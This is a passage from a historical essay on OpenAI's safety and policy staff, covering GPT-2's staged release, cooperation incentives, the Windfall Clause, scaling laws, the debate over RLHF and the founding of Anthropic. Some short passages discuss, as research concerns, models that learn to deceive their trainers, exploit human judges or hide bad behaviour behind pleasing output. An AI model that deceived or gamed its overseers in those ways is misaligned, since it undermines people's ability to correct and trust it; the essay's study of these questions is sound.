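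OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the full GPT-2 model about 95% of the time, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. If a website had 10,000 posts, 100 of them by GPT-2, and the detector was wrong about 5% of each kind, it would catch 95 of the GPT-2 posts but also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote. About five in six of the flagged posts would be human-written.

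OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It is hard to tell whether this means the danger was imaginary, because for most of the period the public had only the weaker versions. Trolls can also make up rumours quickly themselves, and may not bother with a model that takes some technical skill to run. The delay protected people for less time than the schedule suggests, because in August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy they had trained themselves, as large as the model OpenAI was still holding back.

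*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of the field, describes the delay as a way to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. It also recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that outside testers need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. OpenAI had chosen its own partners, which gave groups that wanted to work on the next model some reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

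### How much the cohort contributed to the decision

The GPT-2 release followed the 2018 report closely. OpenAI considered misuse before publishing, shared the model with selected organisations, explained its reasons publicly and borrowed "responsible disclosure" from computer security, a field the report had suggested looking to. The same people were also involved. Clark now ran the policy team, Brundage had joined it from FHI, and Amodei was a co-author of the GPT-2 research paper. O'Keefe reported that policy staff also worked alongside the technical team on GPT-2.

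This is the strongest case for the cohort's influence on how OpenAI published. Without the cohort, OpenAI might still have withheld the model, since Sutskever, another co-author of the research paper, had favoured growing secrecy since 2016. But it would probably have given a shorter explanation, and it might not have invited outsiders to look for problems.

The wider effect is harder to judge. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that some people still recommend staged release, but its author, Irene Solaiman, had worked on GPT-2's release. She also describes how staged release can fail. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the model itself, but someone leaked the model after 12 days.

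### The charge of hype

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 were overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. OpenAI had given a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration of the model, so sceptical researchers could read journalists' accounts of how alarming it was but could not test the claim themselves.

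The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published arguments for and against releasing the full GPT-2 model. The open letter *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* pointed out that researchers had begun to use large language models as starting points for their own systems, so withholding one would hinder science. People also compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had made pictures easy to fake without destroying public trust. In reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fakes had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

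Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches and researches machine learning, took a more tentative position the day after the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he assessed the decision against the recommendations of the malicious use report, which the institutes had helped to write, and agreed with the report that such questions need people from many fields. He set out the case for release because he thought it had not yet had much careful attention, but he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

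Three members of the policy team answered the charge on the day of the announcement, in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Brundage said laboratories had withheld models and code before, but OpenAI was doing so explicitly because of concerns about misuse, and had announced it in a way meant to start a debate and establish a norm. Amanda Askell stressed honesty, saying that people who disagreed could at least see how OpenAI had reached its decision.

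Clark compared OpenAI to a company whose lawn mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not lead their press strategy with the leak, but OpenAI led with the flaws in its technology because Clark thought reporters wanted to cover the flaws of AI and might produce a better discussion if given an example.

His answer partly supports the charge, because it describes a deliberate attempt to get press coverage. But the concern may still have been real. A company that only wanted to look powerful, or to keep its technology from competitors, would have had little reason to give the whole model away nine months later.

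### The argument over how to remember it

In March 2025 OpenAI described the episode differently, writing that it had treated GPT-2 with far more caution than the model's power seemed to deserve, which would be the way to prepare if AGI were going to arrive in one sudden leap. It now expected gradual progress, and preferred to release systems, watch how people used them and improve the safeguards.

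Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, accused the company of rewriting history. He said GPT-2's release had been "100% consistent" with the gradual approach OpenAI now favoured, and that "none of it" had depended on expecting a sudden leap.

Evidence from 2019 supports his account of the motive. OpenAI's announcement gave misuse as the reason for withholding the model, and a spammer can misuse a text generator whether AGI comes suddenly, slowly or never. On the day of the announcement, Brundage himself told 80,000 Hours that the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". Five months later, he, Askell and Gillian Hadfield described sudden leaps as one hypothesis among several and a race with a definite finishing line as speculative. Other people at OpenAI may have expected a leap, but the staff who explained the decision did not base their reasoning on one.

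His claim about the method is slightly weaker. He said that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. That fairly describes May to November, but in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss the matter again.

Brundage mostly worried that if GPT-2 became the standard example of needless caution, the company would "just keep shipping" unless people who raised concerns in future could produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, also thought OpenAI seemed to be preparing to justify departing from its earlier standards.

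### Why companies cut corners

In July 2019 Askell, Brundage and Hadfield gave the policy team's most complete account of why a well-meaning company might neglect safety. Most companies make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues thought all of these pressures were weaker for AI. A hospital cannot easily tell how safe a complicated model is. Even the company that built it may not know, and regulators know less than the company does. Many of the people harmed are also not customers. If a court buys biased software for assessing defendants, for example, the software harms the defendants but the court keeps paying for it.

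Competition makes this worse. If one company tests less to finish sooner, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to test less too. They may all end up in the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues analysed this as a choice between cooperating, by maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, and defecting. The invented numbers below illustrate what the choice is worth to one company.

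| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 12 | 4 |

A company does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 4, although both would get 10 if they were careful. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 3 on any company that rushes. A company that rushes (the bottom row) then gets 9 if its rival is careful and 1 if its rival rushes. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful is worth 10*p* and rushing is worth 9*p* + (1 − *p*), so being careful is better whenever *p* is above one half. The fine therefore gives a company good reason to be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful too, but otherwise the company will still rush.

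Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more likely. The fine in the example provides two of them by making it less attractive to exploit a careful rival and to rush together. The others are greater trust, a larger reward when everyone is careful, and a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone. The researchers proposed correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on shared technical problems, letting outsiders oversee more of the work, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. Companies could do all of this and still compete in every way except by being less careful.

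They acknowledged the argument's limits. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but in some markets companies do better by entering late and learning from the leader. It also treats companies as if they cared only about profit. The three of them did not believe this, and they feared it could come true if people kept saying it.

Particular decisions at OpenAI are hard to connect to this paper. Its definition of responsible development includes a willingness to delay releases, but OpenAI had already delayed GPT-2. The paper seems to have offered a theory of what the policy team was already doing more than it changed what the team did.

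### Making promises checkable

By 2020 many companies had published principles for ethical AI. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that these principles are not binding and that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company is following them. It argued that passengers trust aeroplanes because of the laws, standards and institutions that keep them safe, not because manufacturers advertise their commitment to safety.

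"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" urged developers to make claims that evidence could support or refute, and gave ten recommendations for making this easier. It recommended that developers pay people who find bias or safety flaws, share information about accidents, and have teams attack their systems to find weaknesses (red teaming). It also called for a task force to work out how to conduct and fund independent audits, and for governments to pay for more computing power at universities so that academics could check companies' claims.

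FHI and the Cambridge centre supplied 8 of this report's 59 authors, or 14%, compared with 42% for the malicious use report two years earlier. Ten authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and others came from Google, Intel and universities in several countries. Brundage was the first author of both reports, but had moved from Oxford to OpenAI in between. OpenAI now had some of the knowledge that had come from Oxford in-house, and people with no known tie to effective altruism were adding to it.

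OpenAI later adopted some of these practices. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it had more than 50 outside experts try to make the model misbehave. This practice, called red teaming, was already common in computer security, so the report was at most part of the reason OpenAI adopted it.

OpenAI's own Charter falls well short of the report's standard. Outsiders could count the papers OpenAI published each year, but they could not check whether OpenAI would have helped a rival or had judged a rival's values fairly.

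### The Windfall Clause

The most concrete proposal for sharing AI's benefits came from FHI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggested that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. All six authors listed FHI's governance centre as their institution, although O'Keefe gave an OpenAI email address. Bostrom had suggested a similar clause with the same name in *Superintelligence*.

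The promise works like income tax, except that the bands depend on the size of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion a year.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the band | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
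| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under a tenth of its profit. In 2019 the first threshold would have been about $88 billion, well above Apple's profit that year.

Signing would therefore have cost very little on average. O'Keefe and colleagues gave a company what they considered an optimistic 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060. After discounting for the long wait, they estimated the expected cost at about $650 million in 2019, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor had given in cash in 2015. They thought American law would allow such a promise, because courts judge a company's decision by what it could have expected at the time. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million.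 The options later brought in more than $5 billion, but nobody considers the grant unlawful just because the company succeeded.

"The Windfall Clause" concedes that a tax might be better, but argues that a campaigner need only persuade a few companies to sign the clause, and that the money could cross borders. It has less to say to people who expect companies to escape through loopholes. It argues that good drafting would help but could not stop a company determined to break its word.

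There is no public sign that OpenAI signed a windfall clause. It did cap investors' returns, but it announced that cap nine months before *The Windfall Clause* appeared. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way of distributing profits when taxes might not be enough, but this is not independent support, because Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

### Bias and work

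Karen Hao, Timnit Gebru and others say that this network cared about distant catastrophe and neglected the people AI already harms. The malicious use report partly supports them. Brundage and colleagues excluded biased algorithms because researchers had already paid more attention to unintentional harms, and mass unemployment because it was an indirect threat. But they also excluded careless races between AI developers, a favourite subject of people who worry about extinction, and concentrated on crimes and abuses possible within five years.

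The later papers fit the criticism less well. Askell and colleagues mention bias in lending and criminal justice, the loss of privacy to facial recognition, and job losses from automation. The 2020 report cites most of these harms as its motivation, along with digital addiction and worse working conditions, and recommends rewards for finding bias and tools for protecting privacy. It also acknowledges that Western academics and technology employees wrote many of the existing ethical principles, which may not represent other people. One of the four outside groups that studied GPT-2 looked for bias.

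O'Keefe and colleagues give job loss as the first motive for the Windfall Clause and inequality as the second. The money could fund retraining, or useful activities that the market doesn't pay for. But this help would come late. A translator who lost her job to software in 2019 would have received nothing, because no company's profits were high enough to trigger a payment.

Clark told Congress that when researchers showed that AI systems were biased, the companies running them usually made real changes, which suggested that norms could work without new laws. He was treating people who studied present harms as a model for his own field.

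The policy team did write about present harms, but none of its papers has harm from an existing product as its main subject. The papers often use bias and job losses as examples in arguments about how AI companies should behave in general. They mention problems such as wrongly refused loans but contain few suggestions for helping the people affected.

### What bound OpenAI

The papers on misuse, cooperation and verification contained only recommendations. The Windfall Clause would have legally bound only companies that chose to sign it.

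The Charter had somewhat more force. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting OpenAI's obligation to the Charter ahead of their own financial interests. An investor would therefore have had trouble suing OpenAI for an expensive act of caution. The Charter said that OpenAI's main duty was to humanity, but the agreements gave outsiders no way to demand such caution.

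For years OpenAI continued to cite its promise about assisting a rival. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it among the ways the company had tried to give itself the right incentives. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 left the promise out. Sam Altman had written that month that AGI was like a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

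That is a serious argument against the promise. If the two leading laboratories joined forces, one group would control AGI, and the Charter itself warned against concentrating power. But dropping the promise was also convenient for OpenAI, which would otherwise have had to explain why it was still competing with Anthropic. Anthropic was founded by people who had worked under the Charter, and by then it was an obvious candidate for the "safety-conscious project".

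The cohort changed how OpenAI handled GPT-2 for nine months. This set a precedent but no rule, so OpenAI could decide differently about the next model. Askell and colleagues had described a stronger arrangement, in which American nuclear power companies inspect one another through an industry body. The chemical industry has a similar scheme for regulating itself, but the nuclear scheme has a better reputation, possibly because a government agency monitors it and can punish companies that fall short.

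## Did the cohort slow the race or speed it up?

Caution among OpenAI's safety and policy staff delayed the full GPT-2 by nine months. In the same years, some of those people measured how fast AI training was growing, helped find a formula that predicts how much language models improve as they get larger, and led the project that built GPT-3. Others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which later went into OpenAI's products. People who think the network fuelled a race believe this work sped up AI far more than the GPT-2 delay slowed it.

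### Measuring the growth in computing

In *AI and compute*, published by OpenAI in May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated how much computing had gone into training the best-known AI systems since 2012. They measured it in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day. AlexNet, a 2012 system that recognised images, took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, or less than a week on two graphics chips. By the end of 2017 the largest training runs used over 300,000 times as much. The amount had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Doubling every two years would have given only a sevenfold increase over the same period.

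Amodei and Hernandez concluded that the trend might continue, so work on safety and misuse had to start at once. But a later addendum suggested that governments pay for more academic AI research, and the post invited readers to apply for jobs at OpenAI. Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that his team's measurements should inform policymakers, people deciding whether to work on AI, and people in industry. The same graph might have prompted a minister to start preparing for powerful AI and an investor to buy shares in a chip company.

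The graph probably did little to speed things up. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* pointed out that it describes only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on the computing power that a typical talented researcher can use, the figures imply little about the future. Growth in the largest training runs also slowed in the two years after the graph appeared, so they provide no evidence that it persuaded companies to spend more. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days in 2020, only about twice as much as the largest run of 2017, whereas the old trend would have predicted several hundred times as much.

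### Scaling laws and GPT-3

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues published in January 2020, was more useful to someone planning to build a large model. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data and training, loss falls as the number of parameters (N) rises:

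loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for GPT-2, which had about 1.56 billion parameters, and 1.60 for GPT-3, which had 175 billion, about 112 times as many. At a loss of 2.30, predicting the next piece of text is about as uncertain as guessing among ten equally likely options, compared with five at a loss of 1.60.

That is a modest improvement for a very large increase in size, but it is predictable. A laboratory could train a few small models cheaply, draw the curve, and forecast how well a model costing tens of millions of dollars would predict text. Without the curve, the laboratory would have had to ask its funders to risk that money with no such forecast.

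The idea of scaling came to OpenAI partly through industry. Amodei told Big Technology that at Baidu he had watched speech recognition improve along "very smooth trends" as models grew, and that this had a big impact on him. He would have learned this at Baidu even if he had never met an effective altruist.

OpenAI gave Amodei 50% to 60% of its computing power to build GPT-3. Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and 29 colleagues described the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Given a few English words with their French translations, GPT-3 could translate the next word without further training. Customers could therefore use one model for many jobs by writing a few examples, which made it much easier to sell.

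Few of the people who did this work had strong ties to effective altruism. Amodei is the only one of the scaling laws paper's ten co-authors with an established strong tie, and he, Amanda Askell and Daniel Ziegler are the only three among the GPT-3 paper's 31. The network's influence on scaling therefore came mostly through one man, though he controlled half the laboratory's computers. OpenAI would probably have built a very large language model without him eventually, but it might not have done so by 2020. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were already planning a $100 million data centre in 2017.

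### Why worried people built larger models

Jack Clark told Big Technology that Amodei looked at the technology and "assumed it would work". Clark said that anyone who assumed AI would become as smart as a person could not help being concerned about safety. That explains why Amodei was worried, but not why he built GPT-3 rather than refusing to.

One reason for building it was that some safety research needs capable models. Paul Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to come when researchers can study systems much closer to being dangerous, because such systems can show interesting forms of reward hacking and deception. OpenAI's work on summaries supports him on a small scale, since researchers could study how a model exploits its human judges' habits only because the model could write a summary.

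The other reason was that a laboratory with the best models gets more attention from governments and competitors, and safety staff who help build those models have more say over what happens to them. Anthropic's founders later applied this reasoning to their own company. According to Big Technology, they planned to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would put pressure on other companies to do the same, and publish most of what they learned.

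However, both reasons would apply equally well to the next model and the one after that. A more capable model is nearly always more informative for safety research, and a lab that falls behind always loses some influence. A reader commenting on Christiano's defence of his work compared the reasoning to advancing civilisation as fast as possible because a more advanced civilisation would be better at alignment, and called this a very risky plan.

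The argument needs a stopping point, such as a level of ability that a laboratory will not exceed until it can detect deception reliably. The Charter said when OpenAI would help a rival but set no level at which OpenAI would pause its own work. Without such a level, an employee who accepted the argument in 2018 would have had no clear reason to reject it in 2020, when OpenAI's largest model was over a thousand times the size of the first GPT, which had 117 million parameters.

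### Christiano's defence of RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he still stood behind his work of 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions and train it to favour the ones they rated highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people cannot always judge consequences and a system might behave well until it had a chance to do serious harm. But before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in the deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start fixing its flaws.

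Members of the safety team quickly moved the method from safety research into products. Christiano recalled that the 2020 work on summaries refined the method until it seemed "production-ready". Some of his team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, and this effort eventually became a separate team led by Ryan Lowe.

In his post, Christiano gave several answers to people who thought RLHF had done more harm than good by making AI more profitable. He thought RLHF made little difference to companies' income at that point, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought it generally unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared that to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones.

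He also thought delay could make progress more abrupt later, a problem people in the field call an overhang. If laboratories refused to use RLHF while the underlying models kept improving, the public would see clumsy products and assume that AI was weak. When someone finally made the models easy to use, several years of progress would seem to arrive at once, and investment would surge. The same applies to spending, since a company that already spends $10 billion on a training run has less room for a sudden hundredfold increase than one that spends $1 billion.

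Christiano thought this would "claw back most of the benefits" of going slower, but not all of them, so the safety research had to outweigh the remaining harm from speeding up. His argument is therefore narrower than the general case for building larger models. It could justify a method that speeds AI up by a few days and teaches researchers a lot about alignment, but not just any acceleration.

Another worry is that RLHF hides problems. A model trained to please people stops doing things that look bad but may still do bad things that look fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to create realistic examples of systems misleading their overseers. He conceded that if training on human judgements can never align advanced AI, most of the benefits he claimed are not real, but he did not accept that premise. One argument for it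 is that a system might learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures. Christiano called this a completely open question. He thought the existing arguments made such deception plausible but could not justify a probability of 90% rather than 50%.

### The argument over ChatGPT

Christiano published his defence about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found it very confusing that anyone could call RLHF unimportant at that point, since he thought it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. No other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the meantime except Anthropic, which employed many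 of the same people.

Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons. It was a conversational assistant for the public instead of a tool for programmers, it was easy to try, and people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought someone would have made them notice sooner or later, probably by the release of GPT-4. He also thought Habryka gave single events too much credit. If ChatGPT, the original GPT-3, Google's decisions and Microsoft's money each get credit for a huge share of AI investment, the shares add up to far more than the total.

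The two sides were closer than they had first seemed. In the comments under the post, Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. According to the reply, this was plausible and would bring AGI forward by an estimated one or two weeks, or less if the increase lasted only a year. A broader guess for the whole ChatGPT release was one to four weeks. Habryka thought money that followed ChatGPT was perhaps three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. If so, the estimate of one or two weeks rises to between three and ten.

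Christiano's estimate for himself was much smaller. He "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI from 2017 to 2020, though not among the top ten. He thought he had increased the rate of progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, a 0.3% increase speeds progress up by a little over four days. Amodei directed GPT-3, so his figure would presumably be much higher.

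Readers tried to test how much RLHF had mattered by comparing two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on demonstrations and highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. One reader who had used the older version for conversations found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it was released. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, including the data, so neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF.

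Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, behaved so erratically in early 2023 that a later comment described it as "economically unviable". This behavior would be strong evidence that RLHF made chatbots saleable if Microsoft had used the best available alternative to RLHF to train it, but the claim that Microsoft did so rested on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen.

It is even harder to tell whether somebody else would have developed RLHF for language models anyway. Christiano thought so, writing in another reply to Habryka that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and that Schulman would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with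 five others, so he is an imperfect example of what would have happened without safety-minded researchers.

Another reader challenged the whole defence, arguing that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the early work achieved nothing for safety either, and if they would not have, it was responsible for the harm. The reply was that when and how something is done also matters. This is reasonable, but it applies to the harms as well as the benefits. Christiano has to show that starting a year or two earlier helped alignment researchers more than it helped companies selling chatbots. He could be right, since companies had other ways to improve their products, while alignment researchers badly needed something to study.

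On these figures, RLHF brought powerful AI forward by days or weeks. Habryka was more worried about a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more than that, and averages are of little help in assessing that risk. But RLHF was only one cause of ChatGPT, and Christiano was only one of the people behind RLHF. GPT-3 is better evidence that the cohort sped AI up, because Amodei directly controlled the project and the model showed other companies that scaling would be worthwhile. The documented evidence that the cohort slowed AI down is the staged release of GPT-2, but two graduates reproduced the model before OpenAI finished releasing it. Up to 2020, the cohort probably sped AI up on balance, though nobody has produced a good estimate of how much.

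### The Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3

GPT-3 also made OpenAI more dependent on outside money, because it cost tens of millions of dollars and donations to the nonprofit could not pay for many projects of that size. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm that could take investment. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

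The deal contained one provision that fitted OpenAI's original purpose. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access if its board decided that AI had become able to outsmart humans. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, presumably because such AI seemed remote. The provision would not have helped a safety researcher who wanted to hold back GPT-3, which was clearly not AGI.

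According to Karen Hao's *Gods and Demons*, Amodei thought that Sam Altman had not been open about the deal, and that he told people whatever would win their agreement and they found out too late. Amodei considered this worse than the ordinary manoeuvring of a Silicon Valley executive, because he took seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation and Altman would be in charge of it. But his own research had shown that progress required enormous amounts of computing, which someone had to pay for, so he could not object to Microsoft's money nearly as easily as a safety group content with small models could have.

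OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened the model to selected customers in June. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and got text back, without receiving a copy of the model. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", which Amodei and Clark co-wrote, had listed this kind of access two years earlier as a way to limit misuse. The release therefore drew partly on the cohort's ideas, but it also started OpenAI's business of selling language models.

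Big Technology reports that Amodei did not control decisions about when to release models, how to deploy them, whom to employ or how to present the company, and that his group and the leadership had very different ideas about all of these. "Many of those things," he said, "are not things that you control just by training the models." This is good evidence of a dispute over releases in general, but it does not establish whether Amodei wanted to hold GPT-3 back, or for how long.

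Amodei's experience is evidence against a simple version of the argument for influencing the company from inside. He was vice president of research, his future brother-in-law had joined the board in 2017, and he had more of the company's computers than everyone else combined. If he could not decide when to release his own model, a junior safety researcher had little hope of doing so.

### Who left and who stayed

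The departures happened over several months. OpenAI announced Amodei's on 29 December 2020, and readers of the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* worked out many of the others from Twitter and LinkedIn.

| Person | Left OpenAI | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah | December 2020 | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish | Around the turn of the year | Co-founded Anthropic |
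| Tom Henighan, Benjamin Mann, Nicholas Joseph | Around the turn of the year | Joined Anthropic at or near its start |
| Amanda Askell | February 2021 | Joined Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Start of 2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center |
| Jacob Jackson | Around the turn of the year | Worked on his own project, same.energy |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2019 | Moved to DeepMind |
| Miles Brundage | Stayed until 2024 | Left after leading OpenAI's policy research |

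Kaplan, first author of the scaling laws paper, is usually counted as Anthropic's seventh founder. As far as public evidence shows, only two of the seven, the Amodeis, had strong ties to effective altruism when OpenAI hired them. Four of the seven (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei) had worked on both scaling laws and GPT-3. OpenAI therefore lost many of its leading experts on making models larger, as well as many of its safety staff, to a competitor.

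Christiano left separately and wrote that he had done so to return to theory. When Filan (2021) interviewed him in late 2021, he was working at the Alignment Research Center and was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on human feedback, took over his team at OpenAI. OpenAI therefore still had a safety programme and kept recruiting for it, but it had lost the people who ran the original one and had the most authority inside the company.

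### The reasons they gave

OpenAI's public announcement in December 2020, *Organizational update*, said that Amodei and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". It said that Amodei had always shared the goal of responsible AI and that OpenAI supported the move. It mentioned no disagreement, but employers rarely do when they announce departures.

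That account may well have been honest about what the people who left were planning. Amodei told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that when the company started they "didn't have any idea" how it would make money. If they had left mainly to sell a rival product, they would probably have had some idea of how to make money from it.

Later explanations were much harsher. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and have sincere motives, and that anyone who works for a dishonest leader is "just contributing to something bad". Clark said that by the end the group spent half its time trying to convince others of its views and the other half working. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy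 enough to control such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflict between Altman and Amodei also played a part.

Big Technology describes two factions at OpenAI that came to dislike each other intensely. Amodei's long memos about values inspired some colleagues and struck others as heavy-handed, and he sometimes disparaged projects he didn't believe in. Some people at the company thought he was using safety to take control of it.

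This is hard to separate from the disagreement about safety, because both involved trust. If Amodei had only wanted longer testing before each release, Altman could have promised it. But if Amodei thought Altman would break the promise, no agreement about testing could have kept him at OpenAI. Distrust of a manager is a personal matter in most companies, but in one that expects to build AGI it is also a reasonable safety concern.

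Fortune (2025) noted reports that Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had also questioned Altman's suitability as leader. Neither left with the Amodeis. Their doubts make it less likely that Amodei's complaint was only a private quarrel, though they came later and may have concerned different events. However, Anthropic has benefited from the story of a principled split, and Hao says it emphasized the contrast with OpenAI as it established itself. The founders' later explanations are probably sincere, but a company's account of its own founding also helps it recruit staff.

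Brundage's decision to stay shows that someone could share many of the group's worries and still think OpenAI was worth influencing. The departures are therefore weak evidence that working from inside had become hopeless, and better evidence that the group had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders.

### What happened when the leavers ran a company

People who favoured influencing OpenAI from inside could blame disappointing results on Altman or Microsoft, so Anthropic is a better test of what safety-minded researchers do when they are in charge.

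They built Anthropic into a very large company. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and one of Anthropic's first investors, had expected an interesting research laboratory. He said Amodei had promised to lead a very small company, "which he did not". Anthropic tried to stay below 150 employees until its Claude chatbot became popular in 2023. When it first sold shares to the public, in November 2026, it had more than 5,000 employees, and investors valued it at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day.

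Part of the safety community had turned against Anthropic by then. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, demanding a ban on letting AI systems build more powerful AI by themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it had tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe and a careful company can also succeed commercially.

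Anthropic has proved that it can succeed commercially. To show that it also slowed the race or made it safer, a defender would need cases in which competitors took costly precautions because Anthropic had taken them first. The evidence on speed is mostly unfavourable. Amodei told early investors that his team could build leading models for a tenth of the usual cost, which gave them a good reason to invest but would also make the race cheaper to enter. In Anthropic's favour, ChatGPT started the chatbot boom in November 2022, and Anthropic did not release its own chatbot until the following July.

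This is only indirect evidence about OpenAI before 2021. Anthropic's founders were a selected group, they faced a rival they had helped to build, and most of the company's current staff never worked at OpenAI. But commercial pressure evidently persists even when people who fear AI run the company. Some of the pressure the cohort met at OpenAI would have existed under almost any chief executive.

By contrast, Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the nonprofit's board, sits on its safety committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He led a research team in 2020, but his new role is in oversight. He knows OpenAI's early history as well as anyone, and he evidently still thinks influence from inside is possible. His appointment reflects what he believes about the future, but it isn't evidence of whether his earlier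 years at OpenAI did any good. He may also have more power on a committee than he ever had as a researcher, in which case his success or failure there would be weak evidence about the cohort's.

### What nobody can now find out

Some of the missing evidence may still turn up. The full 2019 contract would show what Microsoft could demand, and emails from the spring of 2020 might show who wanted to delay GPT-3 and for how long. Requests for computing power might show whether anyone besides Amodei pushed for a model as large as GPT-3.

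Other questions have no such answer. If Amodei had stayed at Google, OpenAI might have trained GPT-3 a year later, or Sutskever might have trained it just as soon. A later GPT-3 might have given safety researchers more time, or Google might have built a similar model first and kept its results secret. OpenAI's safety researchers would also have gone somewhere else. Christiano might have written more theory, and Ziegler might have joined MIRI.

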